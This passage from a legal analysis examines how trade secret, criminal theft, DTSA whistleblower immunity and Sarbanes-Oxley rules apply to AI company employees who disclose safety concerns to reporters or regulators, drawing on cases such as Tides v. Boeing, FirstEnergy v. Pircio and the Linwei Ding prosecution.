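Under Section 1839(5), misappropriation includes acquiring a trade secret that one knows, or has reason to know, was obtained by improper means. It also includes the "disclosure or use" of a trade secret without the owner's consent by certain people, such as those who owed a duty to keep it secret. California's definition, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), also lists disclosure and use as alternatives.

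Misappropriation includes disclosing a trade secret or using it, so a single phone call to a reporter can qualify. The company does not have to prove that the employee sold the secret, that a competitor used it, or that the newspaper printed it.

If an employee learned the secret properly in her job, the company must show that she knew or had reason to know that she acquired it in circumstances that created a duty of secrecy. A signed confidentiality agreement is the obvious proof. But the duty can also arise without an enforceable contract, for example if she accepted access to a project on the understanding that she would keep it secret. She could therefore defeat the contract claim and still lose on the trade secret claim.

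The employee probably does not need to have known that the information met the legal definition of a trade secret. Section 1839(5) expressly requires that knowledge from people who learn a secret by accident or mistake, but the part about people with a duty of secrecy has no such wording.

Her motive is not part of the definition either. Wanting to warn the public could help her resist the extra damages that the DTSA allows for willful and malicious misappropriation, but it does not defeat the claim. The claim fails if the company consented to the disclosure, and that consent can be implied. If a researcher's managers regularly let her brief reporters on a project, she might have a defense for another briefing of the same kind.

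### *Apple v. Lancaster*

In March 2021, Apple brought a trade secret claim against an alleged press source, Simon Lancaster, a product designer who had worked there for more than a decade. *Apple sues ex-employee over secrets allegedly leaked to media* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that Apple accused him of giving secrets to a media contact in exchange for favorable coverage of a startup he had invested in. Apple said the secrets included details of unreleased hardware, unannounced feature changes and future product announcements. It also alleged that he became more useful to the reporter after he left the company.

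Apple made two further allegations against Lancaster that would not apply to most whistleblowers. Law360's *Apple Inc. v. Lancaster* reports that Apple accused him of stealing other secrets to help his new employer. iMore's *Apple settles trade secret theft lawsuit with former employee* quotes Apple's complaint, which alleged that he had used his seniority to gain access to meetings and documents outside his job.

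The parties settled in November 2022, so no court decided whether the product plans were trade secrets. Lancaster agreed to pay Apple an undisclosed sum, and a court order barred him from disclosing or using its confidential information without written permission. Apple had a reasonable argument that competitors could have used the plans. Its complaint that the leaks had hurt the morale of the teams working on the products was weaker evidence of a trade secret, because low morale does not show that the plans had value to anyone else.

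An unpaid source who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model would make a more sympathetic defendant than Lancaster as described in Apple's complaint, and a jury might doubt that she acted maliciously. But the DTSA did not require Apple to prove the alleged exchange of favors. If the source disclosed a real trade secret in breach of her duty, her employer could win without showing that she got anything in return.

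### *xAI v. OpenAI*

A person who hands over a secret can be liable even when the recipient is not. A 2026 ruling in xAI's case against OpenAI illustrates this, although the case did not involve the press. xAI was already suing its former engineer Xuechen Li when it also sued OpenAI for allegedly misappropriating its secrets through former xAI employees. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* recounts that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case in February because xAI had not sufficiently connected OpenAI to its former employees' alleged actions.

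xAI tried again with a claim about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that he had revealed how xAI trained its Grok 4 model, including its use of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets, according to The Star's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good.

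An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq describes two problems with xAI's claim. The first was whether OpenAI's staff knew they were being given secrets. xAI alleged that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but the staff could have thought the label meant that the recruitment talks were confidential. The second was that, even if Li had disclosed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them, and Lin held that acquiring a secret in the legal sense requires active conduct. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) also quotes her as writing that asking candidates about their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process".

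None of this would have helped Li. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets "creates exposure for himself". A press source is in a similar position, since she discloses the secret herself and normally knows she has a duty to keep it.

A reporter who receives an unsolicited file could cite Lin's reasoning, but it would not protect her completely. She is more likely than OpenAI's recruiters to know that her source is breaking a promise. Publishing the secret also goes beyond passively receiving it, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects that publication.

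A recipient who asked for specific material would face more legal risk. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that an OpenAI executive had told job candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes from Apple to their interviews. Apple has yet to prove this, but the alleged conduct is much more active than listening to a presentation.

The xAI case could also make companies more careful about bringing weak claims. In July OpenAI asked the court to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees under the DTSA's provision on bad-faith claims. An employee sued over a merely embarrassing disclosure could make the same request, but she would have to show both that the claim was weak and that the company brought it in bad faith.

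### When disclosure becomes a federal crime

Section 1832 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* makes theft of trade secrets a crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison for each offense. A prosecutor has to prove more than a company does in a DTSA suit:

1. The defendant knowingly stole, copied, communicated or received the information without authorization, or attempted or conspired to do so.
2. The information was a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it.
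3. The defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
4. The defendant intended or knew that the offense would injure the owner.

Most deliberate leaks of a valuable secret could meet the first two conditions, and a source often knows that the story will hurt the company. For an unpaid press source, the main argument would be about economic benefit.

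A prosecutor could argue that the source does not have to benefit personally. The statute covers a benefit to "anyone other than the owner", which could include a newspaper that earns money from subscriptions and advertising. If the leak includes a model's architecture, competitors may benefit too, and an AI researcher would know that competitors read the news.

The source's best argument is that knowing about a benefit is not the same as intending it. Section 1832 requires *intent* to convert the secret to someone's economic benefit, while for the injury to the owner, knowledge is enough. A researcher who wants the public to know that a model is dangerous may expect the newspaper to sell more subscriptions without that being her aim. Section 1831, the separate crime of economic espionage, supports this reading because Congress evidently knew how to write a broader rule there. It applies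 to anyone who intends or knows that the offense will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit does not have to be economic.

A court would apply the words of the statute rather than the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), which a prosecutor might prefer. That summary describes a thief who is "aware" that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

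The source therefore has the better argument if she received nothing in return and wanted only to inform the public. Her position is much worse if she accepted money, bet on the company's share price or used the leak to get a job. Even favorable press coverage could count as a benefit. If Apple's allegations against Lancaster are true, he leaked to help a business in which he had a stake, which looks a lot like an intended economic benefit.

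The Digital Media Law Project's *Trade Secrets Law in California* cites California Penal Code section 499c, under which taking a trade secret with intent to appropriate it to one's own use or someone else's can be theft. That wording does not mention economic benefit, so the best defense to a federal charge might not work against a state one.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best-known person convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Starting in spring 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors said he took 1,255 documents in about a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files described the chips, networking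 equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that advertised experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

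Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found insufficient evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The prison term was far below the ten-year maximum for each count, but above the standard range of zero to six months reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

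MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported on October 19 that Ding was appealing his conviction. The Justice Department is appealing the decision to throw out the espionage counts, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat's *ארה"ב זועמת*.

Copying trade secrets with the required intent is theft, even if the employee then decides not to leak them and nobody else ever sees them. At a hearing in Ding's case, Chhabria said that Ding had completed the theft by April 2023, once he had uploaded the files.

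But prosecutors would lack similar evidence against an ordinary press source. Ding had a startup that could profit from Google's technology, and a document that described the plan almost explicitly. A researcher who sends files to a newspaper to expose a danger has no such business. The espionage ruling may also help her, because Chhabria refused to use Ding's dealings with Chinese institutions to infer what he had intended when he uploaded the files months earlier. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor could not prove that a source meant to help a competitor just by showing that the competitor later used what it had read.

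### Trade secret claims over disclosures A and B

The company would have a weak trade secret claim over disclosure A, the researcher's remark that managers released a model over staff objections, because a competitor could do very little with that information. Giving the reporter no document would not protect her, since a trade secret can be disclosed in conversation. The claim would be stronger if she had also revealed what the objectors had found out about the model's design, or if she had spoken before the launch and revealed its date. On these facts, she faces little risk of a conviction under section 1832.

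The slide deck in Disclosure B, by contrast, includes an unreleased model's architecture, which is probably a trade secret if it is new and the company guarded it properly. The researcher had the deck for her own work, so she did not acquire it improperly. But she knew she had a duty to keep it secret, and she sent it to a reporter without permission. That is enough for misappropriation, even if the newspaper never publishes the architecture.

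Whether the test results in the deck are a trade secret is more debatable. Competitors could learn from detailed scores how far ahead the company is and where the model is weak, but they would learn less from a bare statement that the model failed a safety test. If the researcher had removed the architecture slides, the company might still have sued over the scores, but it would have found it harder to prove they were a trade secret.

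She would have a good defense to a charge under section 1832 if she wanted only to warn the public. Sending the architecture would make that motive harder to believe and would also weaken her public-policy defense to the contract claim.

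## The Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity and why it does not reach journalists

An employee who sends a trade secret to a newspaper can lose a lawsuit that she would have won if she had sent the same document to a government official in confidence. The difference comes from section 1833(b) of Title 18, a whistleblower rule that Congress passed in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). Where the rule applies, it defeats trade secret claims under federal and state law and blocks prosecution for trade secret theft.

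Most earlier whistleblower laws protected only a person's job. In the Government Accountability Project's *President Signs "Defend Trade Secrets Act"* (2016), the group's legal director, Tom Devine, welcomed the new immunity because it protected whistleblowers from lawsuits and criminal charges. But section 1833(b) does not stop a company from firing the employee, so she needs another law to protect her job.

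### What section 1833(b) requires

The main part of the rule, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects an employee who discloses a trade secret if she meets all of the following conditions.

**She discloses it "in confidence".** The section does not define this phrase, but it ordinarily means that she expects the recipient to keep the information private. Someone who posted a secret on an agency's public comment page would probably fail this condition, even though she was writing to the government.

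**The employee discloses the trade secret to an attorney or to an official at any level of government.** The disclosure can reach the official "either directly or indirectly", and the official needs no authority over the suspected violation. Before 2016, an exception covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the matter.

**She does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".** She has to suspect that someone broke the law, but she does not have to prove it, and she cannot have any other purpose. The section does not require the attorney to be her own, but if she sent a secret to a newspaper's lawyer so that the paper could publish it, she would not meet this condition, because reporting a violation would not be her only purpose.

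The rule also protects the disclosure of a trade secret in a complaint or other document in a legal proceeding if it is filed under seal, meaning the court keeps it from the public. An employee who sues her employer for retaliating after she reported a suspected violation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case. She must file any document containing it under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order. Charles Erhart, the bank auditor, put some of his employer's information in a public complaint, so Section 1833(b) would not have protected him if that information had included trade secrets.

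A leak to a newspaper fails nearly every condition.

| Condition | Confidential report to an agency | Leak to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| In confidence | Met | Not met, because the reporter wants the information in order to publish it |
| To an official or attorney | Met | Not met |
| Solely to report or investigate a suspected violation | Met if she suspects one and has no other purpose | Probably not met, because she also wants to inform the public |
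| Under seal, for court filings | Does not apply | Does not apply, and giving a reporter a copy of a sealed filing is a new disclosure |

A reporter's promise of anonymity doesn't change this. It keeps the source's name secret, whereas the statute is concerned with the company's information.

### Peter Menell's proposal and the Senate record

The rule came from Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), he argued that companies were increasingly suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking confidentiality agreements. Courts recognized a limited privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, but it depended on what the information was, why the employee disclosed it and how she got it, so few people could predict whether it would protect them. A company could sue an employee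 who had told only the government, even though the secret was still safe.

Menell proposed letting employees disclose secrets to people who already have a duty to keep them. Federal officials face penalties for publishing trade secrets without authorization, and lawyers have to protect their clients' confidences. The government could therefore learn about a crime without the company losing its secret to competitors. Reporters have no such duty, and their job is to publish, so letting employees disclose secrets to them would have defeated that purpose.

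Congressional staff noticed a draft of Menell's work while preparing the DTSA. Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017) says that section 7 of the Act, which created the immunity, implements his proposals.

Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley sponsored the amendment that added the immunity, and the Senate passed the bill 87 to 0 on April 4, 2016. Neither senator mentioned reporters in his statement. Grassley told the Senate that the amendment would protect whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets "confidentially to the government", according to the Congressional Record's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2015* (2016). Leahy's statement, printed in the Record with Durbin's *Defend Trade Secrets Bill* (2016), described disclosures "in confidence to law enforcement or an attorney".

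The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), mentions the press in a footnote about judges' power under the DTSA to order the seizure of stolen secrets without warning the person who has them, not about the immunity. The footnote states that the Act is not meant to restrict the First Amendment protections of "members of the press" and that courts should apply the Act consistently with *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, the Supreme Court's decision about the illegally recorded phone call.

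The committee report's footnote could help a newspaper but does little for the newspaper's source. It describes a journalist who publishes information that "another party" obtained improperly, and in a leak case the company will argue that the source is that other party. Even for the newspaper, the footnote is only persuasive authority, because a committee report is not law and *Bartnicki* did not decide whether publishing trade secrets is protected.

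### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision on the immunity went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company. In September 2016, days after Unum's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation, security cameras filmed him leaving the office with boxes and a shopping bag full of documents. He gave documents to his lawyer, and Unum sued. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Judge Timothy Hillman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secret claims. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to establish. Unum's complaint did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to the lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else.

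Hillman also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court and destroy their copies, and he forbade Loftus to give them to any third party without permission. Menell criticized the decision in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). He argued that Congress chose the word "immunity" to spare whistleblowers the cost of defending a lawsuit. If an employee swears that he told only his lawyer or the government, Menell wrote, the company should have to produce concrete evidence that he did something else. He added that the order presumably stopped Loftus from going to the government, which the statute was supposed to encourage.

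An employee first won on this ground in March 2018, in *Christian v. Lannett* in the federal trial court for eastern Pennsylvania, according to *Immunity Granted for First Time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Grimes, 2018). A dismissed manager had sued the company for discrimination and, during the exchange of evidence, gave her lawyer more than 22,000 pages of company files she had kept (Foley & Lardner, *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*). The company countersued under the DTSA and lost. The judge accepted that illegal discrimination was a "suspected violation of law", so the immunity is not limited to fraud. The company had also offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyer meant to disclose the secrets to anyone else (Trading Secrets, *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity*, 2018).

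The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early normally considers only what the complaint alleges. A company that sues first can therefore leave out the facts that help the employee. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* advises companies to do this. It notes that employers sued first in *Unum* and in two later cases where employees failed to win early immunity, *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) and *Argos USA v. Young* (2019). In *Bodor*, a federal judge in California could not tell whether the employee had made her complaints to a state agency in confidence.

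#### *FirstEnergy v. Pircio*

The most detailed ruling is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that did audit work for the energy company FirstEnergy. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal that involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. According to the two companies, Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files from a shared workspace after Clearsulting fired him. He gave files to his lawyer, who passed them to the SEC.

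When Clearsulting demanded that Pircio delete the files, his lawyer replied by letter that Pircio had shared them only with him and, through him, with government officials. The companies attached that letter to their complaint. Judge J. Philip Calabrese agreed with Hillman that the immunity is an affirmative defense, but he dismissed the trade secret claims because the companies' own papers established it. The companies argued that further investigation might reveal another motive, which Calabrese called speculation. He added that Pircio's motives did not have to be entirely pure, because nobody alleged that he had disclosed the files more widely than the statute allows.

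A source who has also talked to a reporter could not truthfully send a letter like that one. She might still persuade a court that her report to the government was immune, but probably only after months of expensive litigation.

#### *UL v. Callington*

Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes *UL v. Callington*, the closest case to a press leak found so far. Joshua Callington inspected working conditions in factories for UL, which audits its customers' suppliers. In 2023 he contacted a New York Times journalist and became a named source for an article on auditors' failure to detect migrant child labor. UL said he had moved more than 76,000 documents to his own accounts and given an unknown number of them to the newspaper. It fired him and sued him for misappropriating trade secrets, breach of contract and other wrongs.

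Callington asked the court to dismiss the case under an Oregon law against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. In August 2025, Judge Andrea Wood of the federal trial court in Chicago agreed that his statements concerned a matter of public interest. But she found that whistleblower laws did not establish a public policy protecting him from liability for giving UL's confidential information to the newspaper. She contrasted his leak with disclosures to government authorities and in official proceedings.

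Wood's ruling, as Arnold & Porter describe it, was about public policy rather than the wording of section 1833(b). It is still unfavorable to press sources, because Callington did not get a whistleblower's protection even though his subject was of obvious public importance and a major newspaper printed the story.

These rulings all come from trial courts, so other judges do not have to follow them, but none extended the immunity to a leak to a journalist.

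### The argument that a newspaper story is an indirect report

Because the statute covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", a source could argue that it protects her leak to a reporter. News stories can start investigations, and if a prosecutor read an article containing her evidence of a crime, that evidence would have reached the government through an intermediary.

The main problem is the phrase "in confidence". Pircio's files reached the SEC indirectly, but only through a lawyer who had to keep them private. A published article reaches the official at the same time as everyone else, including the company's competitors. If that counted as an indirect report to the government, the words "in confidence" would have almost no effect.

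The argument would be stronger if the source had asked the reporter to pass the document to an agency and publish nothing. A reporter who agreed would be acting as a courier, and the statute does not require every courier to be a lawyer. But sources rarely go to reporters for this, and most reporters would refuse.

The source would also have to show that she disclosed the secret "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She might cite Calabrese's remark that impure motives do not matter, but he was discussing someone who had told only a lawyer and the government. Someone who goes to a newspaper normally wants the public to know, which may be admirable but is a different purpose from reporting a violation to the authorities.

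An employee might instead give the document to a friendly government official whom she expects to leak it. Formally, she has disclosed it only to the official, but if her messages show that the two planned the leak, she would struggle to prove that she made the disclosure in confidence.

### When a document goes to a regulator and then to a reporter

Suppose a researcher sends a report to a state regulator, hears nothing for three months and then sends the same report to a newspaper. The immunity applies to "the disclosure of a trade secret", so a court should look at each disclosure separately. Her immunity covers the disclosure to the regulator but not the one to the newspaper.

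A federal judge in Utah made a similar distinction in *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), which Calabrese discussed in his opinion. The judge held that the defendants were immune for giving information about suspected health care fraud to a lawyer and the Justice Department. But the immunity did not cover their alleged use of the information to win patients and encourage malpractice suits.

The leak could also weaken her protection for the first disclosure. The company would argue that she had always meant to go to the press and that her report to the regulator was only for show, so she did not make it "solely" to report a violation. The researcher has the better reading of the statute, because that word applies to the purpose of the particular disclosure. The timing would still matter, since waiting three months before the leak suggests that she first hoped the regulator would act, while sending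 both emails on the same afternoon suggests a single plan.

Reporting a secret to the government does not make it public, so an employee cannot defend a leak to the press by pointing out that officials already knew. If a regulator lawfully published the information first, she could repeat what it had published without disclosing a trade secret, but any unpublished details would remain protected.

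### Limits that apply even to a report to the government

#### Dangers that break no law

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law. LawAI points out that it therefore does not protect an employee who discloses trade secrets to warn the government about something dangerous but legal.

California's section 1107.1 can block a contract claim over some reports of this kind, but section 1833(b) would not protect the same report from a trade secret claim unless the employee also suspected a violation of law. She might be able to identify one, such as a false statement to the state about the model's tests.

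#### Contract and property claims

The immunity covers liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law". Breach of a confidentiality agreement is a contract claim, so a court has to analyze it separately. Pircio's employment agreement included the immunity, so Calabrese held that Clearsulting could not sue him for breach of contract over conduct the immunity protected. An employee whose agreement leaves out the immunity would have to rely on a whistleblower statute or the public-policy defense, as Erhart did.

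Claims over the documents themselves can also survive. Hillman based his order against Loftus on conversion, the wrongful taking of property, so he did not need to decide who would win the trade secret claims.

#### Unlawful access

The section contains a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest of it. Under this rule, the section does not authorize or limit liability for acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", except where it expressly provides otherwise. The companies suing Pircio argued that he lost his immunity because he had opened files outside his assigned work. Calabrese disagreed, holding that the rule allows a separate claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) but does not take away the immunity from trade secret claims.

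On that reading, the researcher in disclosure C, who copied an incident report from a restricted folder, could have sent it to a regulator without trade secret liability if she suspected a violation and met the other conditions. She could still have faced a claim over how she obtained the report.

#### The notice employers must give

Employers have to tell employees, contractors and consultants about the immunity in any agreement made or updated after May 11, 2016 that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The agreement can instead refer to a policy document that the company has given the employee and that sets out how to report suspected violations.

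A company that fails to give an employee notice cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney fees from that employee under the DTSA. Exemplary damages can be up to twice the ordinary damages. If a court found that a willful and malicious leak had caused $1 million in losses, for example, the missing notice could save the employee up to $2 million plus the company's attorney fees. IPWatchdog reports that a Michigan federal court enforced this penalty in *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017).

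The penalty for an employer's failure to give notice of the immunity is the one part of section 1833(b) that can help a press source directly, because it does not depend on whom she told. But the company could still seek ordinary damages and a court order against further disclosure. It could also ask for exemplary damages under California's trade secret statute, because the penalty does not limit damages under state law.

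### Whether the law should protect some leaks to the press

The first argument for a press exception is that an employee can meet every condition of the immunity and still achieve nothing because the official channel fails. An agency may lack the staff to investigate, or may have no power over a danger that is legal. It may also be a customer of the company, with its own reasons to keep quiet. Menell's article has a section on whistleblowing when the intermediary is not trustworthy, so he recognized a version of this problem in his own proposal.

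Some scholars think trade secret law already protects too much. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, describe an "alarming extension" of secrecy claims, including in cases involving journalists and whistleblowers. Varadarajan (2014) criticizes the law for making no allowance for a departing employee who discloses risks to public health. The *Callington* case supports their concern, because UL could bring trade secret claims against a man who had helped expose failures to detect child labor.

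The case against an exception is that publication is irreversible. A company still has its secret if an agency mishandles a report, but it can't make a model's architecture secret again after a newspaper prints it. LawAI also warns that if a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets just by hiring its staff. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

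Publication could also make the danger worse. LawAI notes that protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them. For instance, a report that a model failed a biological weapons test might include the exact prompts that got it to help. A source might not recognize the dangerous details, and a reporter with no training in biology would be even less likely to.

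These objections are convincing for weights, architecture and instructions that someone could follow. They are much weaker when an employee discloses only that a model failed a test and the company released it anyway. Congress could write a narrow exception for that kind of fact, perhaps requiring the employee to go to a regulator first and wait for a response. Companies would lose little, because such a fact is often not a trade secret. The exception would mainly help an employee by letting her know this before she spoke, instead of finding out in court. But it would be of little use unless it also covered contract claims.

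Congress has not extended the immunity to disclosures made to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing*, the Ninth Circuit refused to add the media to a whistleblower law that listed other recipients, and a court would probably read section 1833(b) the same way.

### Disclosure B with three different recipients

In disclosure B, the researcher has a slide deck containing an unreleased model's architecture and test results. Suppose she believes the company lied to the state about those results.

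If she gives the deck to a lawyer in confidence, solely to find out whether the company broke the law, she is immune from trade secret liability. The immunity covers the architecture slides too. The statute does not require her to pick out only the relevant pages, and Menell wrote that leaving this judgment to employees without legal training had discouraged people from coming forward. Still, the company could use the extra slides to argue that she had some other purpose, so she would be safer if the lawyer could explain why those slides mattered.

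She is also immune if she or the lawyer sends the deck confidentially to the attorney general's office to report the suspected lie. A cover letter asking the office to keep the deck confidential would help show that it was sent in confidence. The company might then bring a contract claim. Section 1833(b) does not cover that claim by itself, but section 1107.1 might block it.

She has no immunity for sending the deck to a reporter, even if she has already sent it to the lawyer and the attorney general. Removing the architecture slides would not change that.

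If she thinks the release was dangerous but doesn't suspect that anyone broke the law, section 1833(b) does not protect her disclosures to any of the three recipients. The company would find it hard to show that a confidential talk with a lawyer had harmed it, but it would have a real claim over the copy she sent to the newspaper.

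## Whistleblower and labor laws: which of them protect talking to the press

Whether a whistleblower law covers a call to a reporter depends on which workers it protects, which subjects they may report, and who counts as a protected recipient, meaning a person or body allowed to receive the report. Employees who talk to the press usually go unprotected because the reporter is not a protected recipient.

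Most of these laws forbid an employer to retaliate against an employee for a protected report, and let her claim her job back or her lost pay if it does. They do not by themselves cancel the company's claims for breach of contract or misappropriation, so an employee could win her job back and still have to defend a lawsuit over the same disclosure. The exceptions for contract claims are the public-policy defense, which Erhart used, and the few statutes that bar contract terms outright, such as section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code.

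The employee also has to show that the report led to the punishment, which is hard when the company gives another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Some laws require the employee to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. This easier standard does not protect an employee who reported to someone the law does not list.

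### *Tides v. Boeing*

Two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, learned this in 2007. That January they joined a group that checked whether the company's computer controls complied with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law passed in 2002 after a series of corporate frauds. The group had about ten employees and seventy contractors from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. According to Judge Barry Silverman's opinion in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), Tides and Neumann repeatedly complained to managers that the contractors were helping to design the controls they audited. They also said that managers pressed auditors to rate the controls as effective, and that unauthorized users could alter the ratings in Boeing's software.

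In April a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter, Andrea James, left messages for both men. Neither replied at first, because they hoped to settle the matter inside the company. Boeing's policy required employees to refer all press inquiries to its communications department. In late May, James and a colleague came uninvited to Neumann's home, and Neumann told them about the pressure he felt. He later sent James the text of an email in which a manager reminded the auditors not to release information to the media. Tides contacted James in July, after a bad performance review, and forwarded her work emails and internal documents from his Boeing computer.

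The newspaper published its story on July 17 under the headline "Computer security faults put Boeing at risk". By then Boeing suspected leaks and had authorized an investigation that included monitoring both men's work computers and email. When investigators interviewed them two months later, both admitted talking to James and giving her documents. A company review board voted unanimously to fire them.

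Tides and Neumann sued under the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley. It protects an employee of a publicly traded company who reports certain kinds of fraud or securities violations to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to deal with the misconduct. It also covers an employee who acts to "cause information to be provided" to those recipients. The auditors argued that a leak to a reporter may eventually do this, because members of Congress and regulators read newspapers.

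The Ninth Circuit called this a "boundless interpretation" and ruled for Boeing. Silverman wrote that if a disclosure were protected because it might end up with a regulator, almost any disclosure to anyone would qualify and the list of recipients would have no purpose. He contrasted the section with the broader Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees, which courts had read to include disclosures to the press. The Senate committee report on Sarbanes-Oxley also mentioned reports to officials and supervisors who could act on them, but not reports to the media.

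The auditors had also complained to their managers, who were on the list. But their appeal was about what they told the newspaper, and the court held that Boeing could fire them for that. So an employee who reports a problem properly and later leaks it gives the company a lawful reason to fire her, even if the law protected her first report.

The Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to decide whether SOX protects employees who leak to the media, according to Kamping-Carder's *SOX Doesn't Cover Employees' Media Leaks* (2011). Whistleblower Network News called the ruling against protection a major setback in *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011). The Supreme Court declined to review it that October, according to Arnold's *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California and the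 other western states.

The decision left open whether a separate part of the section, which protects employees who help with a legal proceeding about suspected fraud, also covers some disclosures to the media. The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, told the court that it might, but the court refused to consider the argument because the auditors had not relied on it. The argument might help someone whose contact with a reporter was closely tied to a lawsuit, but it would be weak for an ordinary leak.

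### Sarbanes-Oxley and AI companies that sell shares

*Tides* matters more as AI developers sell shares to the public, because Sarbanes-Oxley then covers many more of their staff. The act already covers people at Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. At a private developer, coverage usually starts when the registration statement for a share offering takes effect, not when it is filed. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can look up the effective date in the SEC's public database.

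When the law applies, it protects some reports of safety concerns that would otherwise be unprotected. Suppose a company tells investors it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and a researcher knows it skipped the tests. She might reasonably believe that the company is defrauding its shareholders. She could report this to the SEC, a member of Congress or her own manager. If the company fired her for it, she would have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and the company could not use her employment agreement to force the dispute into arbitration. But if she gave the same facts to a newspaper, she would be in the same position as Tides and Neumann, whom the law did not protect.

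She would also need to connect the problem to fraud or a securities rule. A reckless release that the company described honestly to investors would not qualify.

### Whom each law lets an employee tell

The main laws that might cover an AI employee differ a good deal on subjects and much less on recipients.

| Law | Who it covers | Subjects | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1514A | Employees of publicly traded companies, and of some of their contractors | Certain frauds and securities violations | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors and company investigators |
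| SEC rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | SEC staff |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, supervisors and colleagues with power to investigate or correct the violation |
| California Labor Code § 1107.1, part of SB 53 | Staff at frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, and violations of California's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and certain colleagues |
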